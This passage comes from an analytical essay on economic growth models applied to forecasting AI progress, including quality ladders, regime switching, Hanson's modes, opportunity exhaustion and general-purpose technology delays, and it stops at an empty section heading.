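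The flaw matters little across many industries, because successes keep pace with effort, but it matters a good deal on a single ladder. Suppose h starts at 0.2, research effort stays constant, and ten years pass without a breakthrough. Under Segerstrom's rule h has fallen to 0.1, but under Li's it is still 0.2. Li's rule makes more sense as a description of how research works. A forecaster who doesn't know the true h should still lower her estimate after a long time without a breakthrough, since the delay is evidence that the problem was hard from the start.

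The two models also differ in how a large breakthrough affects later research. In Segerstrom's model, difficulty depends on how much research people have already done, not on what they found, so a million-fold step makes further research no harder than a doubling would. Larger steps then mean faster long-run growth. In Li's model, difficulty depends on the level of quality reached. Larger steps also arrive less often, and long-run growth does not depend on γ.

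Under Li's assumption, a new paradigm would make later ideas harder to find simply by raising A, as the tenfold jump did in the previous section. Segerstrom's assumption avoids this, but a discovery in his model does not make the next improvement easier to find.

### A continuous multiplier in pieces

Quality ladders give modellers a principled way to time the jumps in a takeoff model and to calculate the uncertainty those jumps create. Adding a jump of arbitrary size on an arbitrary date provides neither. The ladder also links the arrival rate of jumps to research effort and to the incentives of those who fund it. Modellers can use the equations for timing and variance without accepting the assumptions about monopoly and profit.

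The rungs are the weak part of a basic quality ladder because they are all the same kind of improvement. If mean growth stays fixed at g = h · ln γ while the steps become smaller and more frequent, the variance, h(ln γ)² = g · ln γ, shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, and growth becomes perfectly smooth in the limit. With software doubling every three months on average, steps of 1 per cent would arrive 279 times a year and give annual log growth a standard deviation of only 0.17. A basic ladder is therefore a continuous multiplier divided into steps, and making the steps larger adds uncertainty without changing what happens after each one.

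The invention of the transistor and any later small reduction in its size would each count as one rung, with the same h and γ afterwards. Allowing unequal steps only lets some rungs raise A more than others, and allowing difficulty to rise can only slow later research. To represent a new paradigm that speeds up later research, a model must let a discovery change the parameters that govern later growth or make a new series of refinements possible, as in models where refinement of each technology eventually runs out.

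## Switches between growth regimes

A regime is a period in which one set of growth parameters holds. Unlike a basic quality ladder, a regime-switching model lets those parameters change at particular moments. Economists use such models to detect changes in the pace of growth and to explain them, but a model that detects changes well may not help explain them.

### A hidden state

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, supposes that average growth depends on a state that nobody observes directly. The state follows a Markov chain, which means that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the present one. A simple version has two states:

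growth in a slow year = slow average + noise

growth in a fast year = fast average + noise

chance that a fast year follows a slow one = u

chance that a slow year follows a fast one = d

The average slow spell lasts 1/u years, so u does much the same job as the arrival rate h.

An observer has to infer the state from growth alone. Let q be the probability, given the data so far, that the present year is fast. Before next year's figure arrives, the probability that next year will be fast is

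q′ = q·(1 − d) + (1 − q)·u

Once growth of x arrives, Bayes' rule gives

new q = q′·F(x) ÷ [q′·F(x) + (1 − q′)·S(x)]

where F(x) and S(x) are the likelihoods of x in a fast year and a slow year.

Suppose software doubles on average twice a year in the slow state and four times in the fast one, with a standard deviation of one doubling in each, and u = d = 0.1. An observer who is sure that this year is slow starts next year at q′ = 0.1. If software then doubles four times, which is 7.4 times as likely in a fast year as in a slow one, q rises to 0.45. After a second such year q is 0.86, and after a third it is 0.97. If software instead doubles only twice in the second year, q falls back to 0.10.

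The observer also needs values for the averages, the noise, u and d. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the likelihood of each year's figure given all the earlier ones. The product of these likelihoods is the likelihood of the whole series, and Hamilton chooses the parameter values that maximise it. When he applied the method to American output after the Second World War, the two states corresponded to expansions and recessions. A typical recession left output permanently 3 per cent lower.

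This method suits recessions because they recur, so the data contain several examples of each state. But a new AI paradigm may start a regime that has never occurred before.

### Hunting, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson tried to forecast an unseen regime by assuming that the next change will resemble earlier ones. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, fits world output since two million BC as a succession of modes, each with a constant doubling time. One version simply adds four exponentials together. The version he prefers has three, and combines each new mode with the old economy by the formula

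output = (old^s + new^s)^(1/s)

At s = 1, this is a simple sum. A larger s makes the transition sharper, and an s near zero makes it very gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, preferred fit | Dominant from | Doubling time, sum of four | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
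| Unnamed | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

The preferred fit has s = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry, s is only 0.094. Hanson's explanation is that better farming freed workers for industry, while industry supplied better technology to farms. With s this low, the new mode's share of the growth rate takes about 430 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

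In the preferred fit, each mode's doubling time is between about 150 and 240 times shorter than the previous mode's. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson's dates for the transition depend on how he measures the length of a mode. The dates 1976 and 1996 had already passed when he wrote, and the others fall between 2067 and 2120.

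The growth forecast is less precise than it looks because it rests on only three ratios. One of them compares hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which is not economic growth. The sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. Its ratios give a next doubling time between about 20 days and 4 years.

Hanson also tested both versions on data up to 1900. The sum of four predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold because it dated the industrial transition forty years too late, though its estimate of industry's doubling time was almost the same as with the full data. But industry was well under way by 1900, so this tests how well the method measures a mode that has already begun. A forecaster in the farming era who knew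 only the step from hunting to farming would have predicted a next doubling time of three to four years. That is fairly close to the 6.3 years in the preferred version, but very far from the 58 years in the sum of four.

### A switch from steady progress

Hanson's curves do not explain why a new mode begins when it does. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) derives a switch from steady progress, without any shock or discovery at the time of the switch. Its model economy has two ways to make the same good. Farms use land, labour and capital, while factories use only labour and capital. Productivity rises at a constant rate in both, but factories would at first be too unproductive for anyone to build one.

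While everyone farms, the amount of land is fixed and the population grows as fast as output, so wages and the rent on capital stay constant. A factory becomes profitable once

factory productivity > (wage ÷ (1 − θ))^(1−θ) · (capital rent ÷ θ)^θ

where θ is capital's share of a factory's costs. The right-hand side stays constant and the left-hand side keeps rising, so the switch must come eventually. If factories start at a quarter of the productivity they need and improve by 1 per cent a year, the first one opens after 139 years. From then on, population growth holds wages down less, because factories do not need land, and living standards start to rise. Farming never stops, since it always pays to use the land, but its share of labour and capital shrinks towards zero.

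Hansen and Prescott compare their model with the historical record. British output per hour rose by about 2 per cent between 1700 and 1780, then 22-fold by 1989. The value of American farmland fell from 88 per cent of GDP in 1870 to 9 per cent in 1990. These facts fit the model, but other accounts of industrialisation would predict them too. Hansen and Prescott also assume that factory productivity was rising long before factories came into use.

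Something similar can happen in AI, because researchers may know of a method long before computing power is cheap enough to make it worthwhile. Neural networks existed for decades before they became the leading approach to image recognition. Suppose the performance of an old method is C^0.1 and that of a new one is 0.3 · C^0.2, where C is computing power and starts at 1. The old method is better until C has grown about 170,000-fold. If C quadruples every year, developers switch after 8.7 years, and performance then improves by 32 per cent a year instead of 15, even though computing power is growing no faster than before.

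In this case, a forecaster could estimate both exponents from small experiments before the switch. This is an advantage over extrapolating from past regimes, but it only works for methods that already exist.

### One smooth curve

Other economists fit the same history without any regimes. Michael Kremer in 1993, and later Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used versions of a single equation:

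growth rate of Y = c · Y^B

Here Y is the size of the economy and c is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. This happens for much the same reason as in a takeoff model. More people have more ideas, and the extra output from those ideas supports more people.

Kremer estimated B at 1.22, using population figures in place of output because he assumed that income per person stayed near subsistence. Roodman added random shocks at every moment and used estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He found a B of 0.55, at which each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. On his graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only gentle waves around a straight line. If extended, the curve reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy may be less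 stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal prediction.

Roodman points out that an endless series of Hanson's modes, like the smooth curve, would reach infinity in finite time. The two accounts differ more about the near future. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that separate modes might mean slower growth than on the smooth curve while the present mode lasts, perhaps followed by a much faster mode.

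Recent growth has been slower than either account implies. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, whereas Hanson's preferred fit implies about 13. In the simple equation, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(B × present growth rate). For output to become infinite in 2047, growth in 2019 would have needed to be about 6.5 per cent a year, nearly twice the actual average since 2000.

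The older data may be too poor to settle the matter. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. When he fitted the equation to population data up to 1700, his range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B equals 1 when any value above zero produces acceleration, but Garfinkel's range also includes zero.

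In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed how much the evidence for accelerating population growth depends on the uncertain population estimate for the year 0. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same pace implies a 100-fold rise over the earlier period, which is plausible without any acceleration.

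Christiano still preferred the smooth curve because it has fewer parameters and three exponentials poorly fit the data after 1500, which are better than the earlier data. Garfinkel gave more weight to differences in how economies grow. Nomadic foragers, for example, can accumulate very little capital. He regarded the two accounts as about equally plausible.

### Straight lines with rare breaks

Whether a series contains a break also depends on the curve one expects it to follow. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grows by a constant amount rather than by the constant percentage economists usually assume. In the United States, it has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.45 per cent of its 1947 level. By 1987 it had doubled, so the same yearly gain was about 1.2 per cent of the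 new level. An economist who expects exponential growth will see a slowdown, even though the yearly gain has stayed the same.

Across 23 countries, ten-year forecasts based on exponential growth had errors 30 to 60 per cent larger than forecasts based on straight lines. The slope of these lines rarely changes. Philippon finds one break in the United States in 130 years, around 1930, which he links to the large-scale use of electricity. Britain had two between 1600 and 1914, in the late seventeenth century and around 1830.

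*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) shows how the American break would have looked to a forecaster using only the data available at each date. With productivity in 1890 set to 1, the estimated yearly gain was about 0.02 until the 1930s and reached about 0.07 by 1950. Neither the straight-line nor the exponential model could forecast the change, and both gave forecasts for the 1950s that were too low. A forecaster would have needed up to two decades of new data to measure the new slope properly.

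### Breaks in AI data

AI data have shown an apparent break in much less time. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score rose by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR reports that this length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024.

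In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling and lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. The correction hardly changes the slope. At 89 days per doubling, the time horizon doubles about 8.2 times in two years. Lowering the last estimate by 20 per cent removes a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

The pace has clearly changed, but it is less clear that it changed all at once. METR's doubling time of 196 days covers the whole period, including the fast years since 2024, so it does not measure the pace before the break. For the period since 2023, METR gives 131 days. A single break would make doubling times shorten as the starting date moves forward, but so would a smooth acceleration like Roodman's. Trying every possible date will also produce a best-fitting break even in a series that has none, so a test for a break has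 to allow for the search.

Even a genuine break could come from higher spending rather than a new paradigm. In the idea production function with λ at 0.5, a 3.6-fold increase in research effort makes progress 90 per cent faster with no change of approach. Faster growth in computing power could do the same. If the index gains a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, it will rise 90 per cent faster when effective compute grows 14-fold a year instead of fourfold.

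Measurement is another possible cause. If developers start training their systems on problems that resemble a benchmark, scores will rise faster than general ability. New test questions may also happen to suit the latest systems.

Reasoning models are a plausible candidate for the new paradigm in this case. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in late 2024, and other developers soon built similar models. To test whether this method caused the break, one would first plot progress against research effort and computing power to rule out spending as the cause, then compare reasoning models with other systems released in the same months. A gap between them would be evidence that the method caused the break, but it could still reflect a one-time rise in level spread over several releases. With only two years of data, such a rise can look like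 a lasting change of slope.

### Adding a switch to a takeoff model

A takeoff model can include a switch by giving software growth, or the returns to research r, two possible values and a random date for the change. Unlike a step on a quality ladder, a switch has an effect that keeps growing. Suppose software doubles twice a year, and a switch would raise this to four times. A switch after one year adds eight doublings by the end of the fifth year, while a switch after four years adds two. If the arrival rate is 0.1 a year and the switch is permanent, there is a 61 per cent chance of no switch in five years, which gives exactly ten doublings. The other 39 per cent is spread between ten and twenty doublings.

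However, the modeller has to assume the faster growth rate, because Hamilton's method can estimate growth in a state only from years spent in that state. Hanson's ratios are a possible substitute, but they come from only two economic transitions, and calculating similar ratios for AI would first require agreement on which past changes were new paradigms.

Another problem with the two-state model is that the chance of a switch does not depend on how much research people do. At u = 0.1, a one-year takeoff would have only a 10 per cent chance of producing a new regime, even if AI systems did more research in that year than people had done in the previous fifty. Hanson suggests making the chance of discovering a new mode proportional to the size of the economy. Transitions then tend to come when the economy reaches a certain size instead of at a certain date, although not very precisely. With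 exponential growth, the middle 80 per cent of transitions would span a 22-fold range of output, or about four and a half doublings.

Neither rule depends on how much more progress the current regime could produce. A switch is equally likely whether researchers have barely started on an approach or have nearly exhausted it.

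## Exhaustion and renewal of a technology

Several economic models track how much further a technology can be improved. Refinement uses up the present technology's possibilities, and discovery creates new ones. The models differ mainly in what makes people stop refining and look for something new.

### A stock that refinement uses up

One equation captures most of the idea. It is a simplified case, not the full model of any economist discussed below. Let B be the remaining opportunity, measured as the number of times refinement can still double the efficiency of software. Research uses it up at the rate

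dB/dt = −δRB

where R is research effort and δ is again a constant for how productive researchers are. Each researcher finds less as the stock shrinks, because fewer improvements are left to find. If research effort stays constant, the stock after t years is

B = starting B · e^(−δRt)

With δR = 0.5 a year, researchers use up 63 per cent of the stock in two years. Doubling R halves that time to one year but does not change the total gain. The table shows this for a stock of ten doublings.

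| Doublings achieved after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δR = 0.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 10 |
| δR = 1 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 10 |

The idea production function allows unlimited doublings, though each may take longer than the last. Here, only ten doublings are possible, and more research only makes them happen sooner.

An AI workforce that grows as software improves does not raise the ceiling either. Suppose each doubling of software raises research effort by 23 per cent (a factor of 2^0.3), the median effect of parallel labour in Forethought's simulation. Researchers then use 63 per cent of the stock in one year instead of two. Progress accelerates at first but slows once fewer than 1/(0.3 · ln 2), or about 4.8, doublings remain. If the present paradigm has less than that left, a gain of under 28-fold, when AI takes over the research, progress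 never accelerates, however productive the researchers are.

### Learning that comes to an end

Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, used history to argue for such a ceiling. If experience in making things always led to better techniques, technology should have advanced fairly steadily for as long as people have made things. But for millennia Europeans used a harness that choked their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. China made extraordinary technical progress until the mid-thirteenth century and then almost none for about 600 years.

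Diminishing returns alone cannot explain the Chinese case. China's population grew enormously during those centuries, and in a model with diminishing returns but no ceiling, a growing population keeps technology improving. Young concludes that experience can teach people only a finite amount about each technology. He also cites a study of fifty years of British steel-rail production, which found no significant gains from experience in the last twenty-five years.

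His model arranges all possible goods in order of sophistication, s. People have invented the goods up to a point N, and have learned all there is to learn about making those up to an earlier point T. The labour needed for one unit of a good is

k · e^(−s) if people have mastered it (s up to T)

k · e^(−T) · e^(s−T) if they have not (s between T and N)

where k is a constant. A more sophisticated good will eventually need less labour, but it needs more at first. A good half a unit beyond T takes 65 per cent more labour than the best mastered good when it is new, and 39 per cent less once people have mastered it. Steamships followed a similar course. They dominated short routes by 1850, but on long voyages they did not fully displace sailing ships until the mid-1880s.

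Two further equations describe how T and N move:

dT/dt = ψ · (workers making goods that people have not yet mastered)

dN/dt = researchers ÷ z

Here ψ is the speed of learning, and z is the research labour needed to move N forward by one unit. Since T cannot pass N, learning stops unless someone keeps inventing.

People invent when a patent is worth at least what it costs. In a stagnant economy, the maker of the most advanced good earns a yearly profit equal to the wages of L workers, where L is the size of the whole workforce. At an interest rate ρ, a permanent profit of that size is worth L/ρ, so nobody invents if

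z ≥ L/ρ

With 100 workers and an interest rate of 5 per cent, invention stops if z is 2,000 years of labour or more. A higher ψ would not help, because people have already mastered everything they know how to make.

If invention does pay, N and T settle into rising at the same steady rate, without cycles. When invention is cheap compared with the size of the market, N moves so far ahead that the newest goods cost too much to sell. Young's example is the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s, which required more precise engineering than British craftsmen could provide. In this situation half of all production workers make goods that still have something to teach, and the growth rate is

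g = ψL ÷ (2 + ψz)

Even if z fell to zero, growth could not exceed ψL/2. Subsidizing invention would only add to the stock of unusable inventions and, for a while, slow growth by drawing workers out of production.

Something similar could limit an AI takeoff if AI systems proposed new approaches faster than developers could make them work. But the limit may be weaker for AI than in Young's economy, because AI developers can assign more researchers to refining an approach, whereas workers in his model learn only as a by-product of making goods.

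### When to stop refining

In Young's model, learning is a costless by-product of production, so nobody has to choose between refinement and discovery. *Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990) centres on that choice. Its researchers can search extensively, for a major discovery, or intensively, for refinements of an earlier one. The model has only two parameters. One shapes the researchers' beliefs about what exploration will find, and the other is the cost of making a discovery relative to that of refining one. Together they determine how often researchers make major discoveries and how far they refine each one.

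A simplified version of Jovanovic and Rob's model, which is not their own, leaves out uncertainty to show how the cost of a discovery matters. A discovery adds no progress by itself but makes a series of refinements possible. The first refinement adds 10 units of progress, and each later one adds 20 per cent less than the last. Researchers do best to look for another discovery as soon as the next refinement would add less progress per unit of cost than the average for the whole cycle, including the cost of the discovery.

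| Cost of a discovery (a refinement costs 1) | Refinements before the next discovery | Average progress per unit of cost | Share of possible progress left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.1 | 51% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 33% |
| 20 | 9 | 1.5 | 13% |

Waves of refinement last longer when discoveries are more expensive. In every row, researchers move on before they have exhausted the technology. A forecaster who waits for progress to plateau before expecting a new paradigm may therefore wait too long, especially if discovery has become cheap.

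### Refilling the stock

*Technological Opportunity and Growth* (Olsson, 2005) treats opportunity as a resource that people can exhaust in the short run but renew in the long run. It represents ideas as points in a space, and people create new ideas by combining existing ones. In *Knowledge as a Set in Idea Space* (Olsson, 2000), normal science runs out of opportunity once it has filled all the gaps between known ideas, and only a paradigm shift can extend the space that those ideas cover.

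Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, summarise the 2005 model in two equations:

dA/dt = refinement

dB/dt = discovery − refinement

The words on the right stand for the yearly amounts of each kind of innovation. B now has the same units as the level of technology, A, and each refinement turns one unit of opportunity into one unit of technology. A discovery adds to B but does not change A, so it raises productivity only once researchers begin to refine it.

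This makes discovery unattractive while refinement is still profitable. In a related working paper, *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?*, Olsson (2001) argues that discovery is so costly and risky that it becomes profitable only when refinement has nearly exhausted the existing opportunities and pushed profits towards zero. The 2005 model also assumes constant returns to research, meaning that each extra researcher adds as much as the previous one, so all researchers choose whichever activity is more profitable. They refine until few opportunities remain, then all turn to discovery. Growth slows towards the end of each paradigm and recovers once a discovery has refilled the stock of opportunities.

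Evidence is mixed on whether discovery is delayed until hard times. Olsson reports some empirical support for a link between slow growth and intense radical innovation, but Freeman and Soete found no support for Mensch's similar claim about recessions. If Olsson is right, a new AI paradigm is unlikely while the current one is still yielding quick gains. However, a fast takeoff would use up those gains sooner and so make discovery worthwhile earlier.

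Growiec and Schumacher drop the assumption of constant returns, so that some researchers refine while others try to discover. Their equations are

dA/dt = δ · (researchers refining)^λ · B^w

dB/dt = κ · (researchers discovering)^λ · A^v − δ · (researchers refining)^λ · B^w

where κ measures how productive researchers are at discovery. The exponent w determines how much refinement depends on the remaining opportunity, and v how much existing technology helps discovery. Both lie between 0 and 1. The economy can approach steady growth smoothly, or it can oscillate as researchers move back and forth between the two activities, without any random shocks.

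Replacing B with A in the first equation gives Jones's idea production function, with β = 1 − w. Jones's model is therefore the special case in which opportunity and technology are equal, so a jump in A alone misrepresents a discovery.

If v equals w and the number of researchers grows at a rate n, technology and opportunity both grow at λn/(1 − v) in the long run. If v is larger than w, opportunity grows faster than technology. Growiec and Schumacher conclude that growth stops if v is smaller than w, because refinement then depletes opportunity faster than discovery renews it. This does not seem to follow from the two equations if a fixed share of researchers keeps working on discovery. Refinement slows as B shrinks but discovery does not, so B cannot fall to zero. Technology would keep growing at a rate that depends on discovery, and growth would stop only if nobody worked on discovery.

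### Experts who never switch

In the models discussed so far, a better technology is equally attractive to everyone. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, agree with Young that the gains from improving any single process are probably bounded, so long-run growth comes from invention. They add that these gains can still be huge. People who have already made most of them may have good reason to stay with the process they know.

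Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) modelled this with a single person who learns about a technology by using it. Long-run growth again requires switching to better technologies, but switching temporarily reduces the person's expertise, and a bigger leap reduces it more. Someone can therefore become so skilled in one technology that she never switches again, and her growth ends. A less skilled person has less to lose by switching and may overtake her.

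For example, suppose an expert produces 95 units a year with the old technology and a beginner produces 60. With the new technology, either would produce 70 in the first year and 100 in every later year. The beginner would produce more from the first year by switching. The expert would lose 25 units in the first year and gain 5 in each later year. If she cares only about this year's output, she keeps the old technology, and the beginner outproduces her from the second year.

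Whether the expert should switch depends on how much weight they give to later years. The stream of later gains is worth 5/ρ, so switching is worthwhile at any discount rate ρ below 20 per cent. In *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, Karp and Lee (2000) found that overtaking can occur when people are short-sighted or discount the future heavily, but never when they are patient enough.

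An AI laboratory in a close race might act as if its discount rate were very high, since it could lose customers, staff and funding if it fell behind for a year. This would make it more reluctant to switch to a new approach, adding to its reluctance to displace its own products. But the model has only one person, who must use one technology at a time. A large laboratory can have a small team work on a new approach while everyone else refines the old one, so it does not have to accept the full drop in productivity at once.

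### Which firms attempt discovery

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Celik (2022), in *Radical and Incremental Innovation*, studied how firms choose between incremental and radical innovation. In their model, managers of different ages and skills sort into different kinds of firm, which the opportunity equations leave out. The amount of discovery therefore depends on which people work at which firms, as well as on how much opportunity remains.

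They tested it with data on firms and their patents. An earlier version, *Young, Restless and Creative* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Celik, 2017), measures the quality of a firm's innovations by the average number of citations its patents receive, and creativity by the share of "superstar" innovators, meaning inventors with outstanding records.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that firms that are "open to disruption", which they identify by their willingness to hire younger managers, are significantly more likely to pursue radical innovation. Much of the association between young managers and radical innovation comes from sorting, because firms that are open to new ideas also hire younger people. After allowing for this, they found that having a younger manager had a small positive effect. Putting younger people in charge of an AI laboratory would therefore probably do little by itself to make it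 look for a new paradigm.

Citations are in one respect a good measure for opportunity models, because they show how much later work builds on a patent. That is closer to what a discovery adds to B than to its immediate effect on A. But inventors may also cite a patent often because it describes a useful refinement. Citations also take years to accumulate, so they can show that a discovery opened a new field only after others have begun to explore it.

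### A ceiling and a reset

In a takeoff model with an opportunity stock, unlike one with a continuous multiplier, refinement of each paradigm would have a ceiling and a discovery would reset the difficulty of further research. If nine of the ten doublings in the simplified equation have been used and one remains, a discovery that adds ten more raises B from 1 to 11. Refinement immediately becomes eleven times as fast, although the discovery has not yet improved the software. By contrast, when a tenfold jump in A entered the doubling-time rule with r at 0.7, the next doubling took a third longer.

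The elevenfold speed-up depends on the assumption that the discovery adds ten doublings. If it added two, refinement would become only three times as fast. None of these models provides a way to estimate that number for a technology that nobody has invented yet. The ultimate limit on software efficiency caps the total doublings that all discoveries can add, but it barely constrains how many any one discovery adds.

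A modeller also has to decide what happens to the old technology's remaining improvements when a new one is discovered. In Olsson's equations, a discovery adds to whatever remains. But if a new approach to AI makes the old architecture obsolete, many of the remaining improvements to that architecture become worthless. If five doublings remain when a discovery worth ten arrives, Olsson's equations would leave fifteen, but obsolescence might leave only ten. The new approach may also start out worse than the old one, as Young's steamships did, and some of its early refinements would then only help it catch up.

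The remaining stock in the present paradigm is hard to measure too, because B does not appear in any data. Researchers can observe the pace of progress, but a small stock used quickly can look much like a large stock used slowly. A stock of ten doublings at δR = 0.5 and a stock of fifty at δR = 0.1 both give an initial pace of five doublings a year. After one year of constant research effort, software has doubled 3.9 times with the smaller stock and 4.8 times with the larger. If random variation has a standard deviation of one doubling a year, a forecaster cannot tell the two stocks apart. After two years the totals are 6.3 and 9.1, a gap of about two standard deviations, which is enough for a reasonable guess. By then, researchers have used 63 per cent of the smaller stock. If research effort is rising, the slowdown takes even longer to show.

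## The slow start of general-purpose technologies

A new technology may not be much use until other inventions follow, which can take years. The first electric motors went into factories laid out for steam engines, and the large gains came only after engineers redesigned the factories. Economists study this delay in general-purpose technologies, which have uses in many sectors but need complementary inventions to be fully useful.

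### Two sides that wait for each other

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines a general-purpose technology by three features. First, it is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input. Steam engines and then electric motors supplied rotary motion to all kinds of manufacturing, and semiconductors supply binary logic to everything from watches to car engines. Second, it keeps improving, as computer memory did when its price fell about 5,000-fold in 15 years. Third, it has what the paper calls innovational complementarities. Improvements in the technology make research more productive in the industries that use it, and innovation in those industries makes improving the technology more profitable.

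The third feature can speed up growth, but it also creates an incentive problem. A better chip makes it worthwhile to design a better computer, and better computers enlarge the market for chips. Yet each side ignores the benefit its research brings to the other. The chip maker has to charge more than its production cost to pay for research, and this margin reduces what computer makers can earn from their inventions. If the chip maker sold chips at cost, computer makers would have the right incentive to innovate, but the chip maker would earn nothing from its own innovations.

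A simplified example shows how the problem compounds. Suppose that

investment by each side = share of the gain it keeps × (1 + 0.5 × investment by the other side)

Each side would invest 2 units if it could keep the whole gain from its research, but invests 0.67, a third as much, if it keeps half. Without the term for the other side's investment, keeping half the gain would only halve investment. The rest of the shortfall arises because each side invests less when the other does.

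Innovation also comes late, because neither side knows exactly what the other will do next. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's dynamic model, the two sides take turns to innovate. When the other side's next product is harder to forecast, each step is smaller and progress settles at a lower level. In 1991, by contrast, makers of personal computers knew that Intel's next processor was due late the following year with about 2 million transistors, so they could do part of the design work before they had one to test. Without such coordination, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect "too little, too late" innovation on both sides.

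A large buyer can sometimes break the deadlock. The United States Defense Department did this for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s, when it was willing to pay for components well beyond existing capabilities and took on part of the risk. Other industries then benefited from the better components.

### Sowing and reaping

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1998) includes the delay in a model of a whole economy. Each new general-purpose technology is better than the last, but manufacturers cannot use it until someone has developed enough components for it. In the first phase, workers leave production to develop these components while manufacturers keep using the old technology, so output stagnates or falls. Once there are enough, manufacturers switch to the new technology and output starts to grow.

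The timing is easier to see in a stripped-down version, in which

output = quality of the technology × number of components × workers in production

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and an old technology with 100 components and a quality of 1. A new technology arrives with a quality of 4 but no components. Ten workers move into development and produce five components a year. Output in the table is scaled to equal 100 before the new technology arrives.

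| Years since arrival | Components for the new technology | Technology in use | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before anyone moves) | 0 | Old | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | Old | 90 |
| 5 | 25 | Either | 90 |
| 6 | 30 | New | 108 |
| 10 | 50 | New | 180 |
| 20 | 100 | New | 360 |

The new technology matches the old one at 25 components because it is four times as good. If it were ten times as good, it would need only ten components, and the slump would last two years instead of five. Moving 20 workers into development would halve the length of the slump but double its depth, so the economy would lose half a year's output either way.

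Sectors can adopt a general-purpose technology at different times. The transistor went first into hearing aids, then into radios, and later into television sets and computers. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1998), Helpman and Trajtenberg show that adoption by one sector after another produces a series of two-phase cycles before sustained growth begins.

Aghion and Howitt tried to fix two problems with the basic cycle in a 1998 chapter on major technological change. One problem was timing. In the basic cycle, the slump starts as soon as the technology arrives, but electricity took decades to have much effect. In their version, a firm first has to find out how the technology could work in its own business, largely by watching similar firms. At first there are almost no firms to watch, so little happens. Later the knowledge spreads quickly, many firms start to experiment at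 about the same time, and the slump starts.

The other problem was that research employs only a few per cent of the workforce, so moving workers into it cannot explain a deep slump. Aghion and Howitt therefore added other costs of the transition, such as unemployment among workers who have to change jobs and the early loss of value of old equipment.

### Several technologies at once

In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey object to some strong assumptions that these early models share. The models allow only one general-purpose technology at a time, and everyone in them recognises it on arrival and can predict its value over its whole life. In reality, several such technologies are usually in use together, and people often fail to see at first how important one will become.

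Carlaw and Lipsey drop these assumptions in *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs*. Their model economy has laboratories that do pure research and occasionally invent a general-purpose technology, facilities that develop applications for it, and industries that make consumer goods. Technologies compete within classes, such as power sources or materials, and may work well or badly with technologies from other classes.

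A new technology reaches its potential along an S-shaped curve. With the values that Carlaw and Lipsey choose, the share of the potential gain that it has delivered after t years is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(7 − 0.07t))

This gives only 3 per cent after 50 years, 50 per cent after 100 years and 89 per cent after 130 years. Because nobody can foresee this path, each facility compares the current productivity of the new technology with that of the existing one and switches when the new one is more productive. If no facility adopts the new technology, the pure researchers keep working on it and the facilities consider it again in every later period.

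Output in the simulation grows by an average of 1.9 per cent a year, with large fluctuations, but the arrival of a single technology does not determine the pattern. Bekar and colleagues report similar results from a 2011 version of the model. A visible slump or surge can occur when two technologies go through the same stages together or when one is unusually powerful. More often, the effects of technologies at different stages cancel out. If new technologies stop arriving, growth slows and eventually stops, much as it does when researchers exhaust a paradigm and nobody discovers another.

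### Electricity and computers

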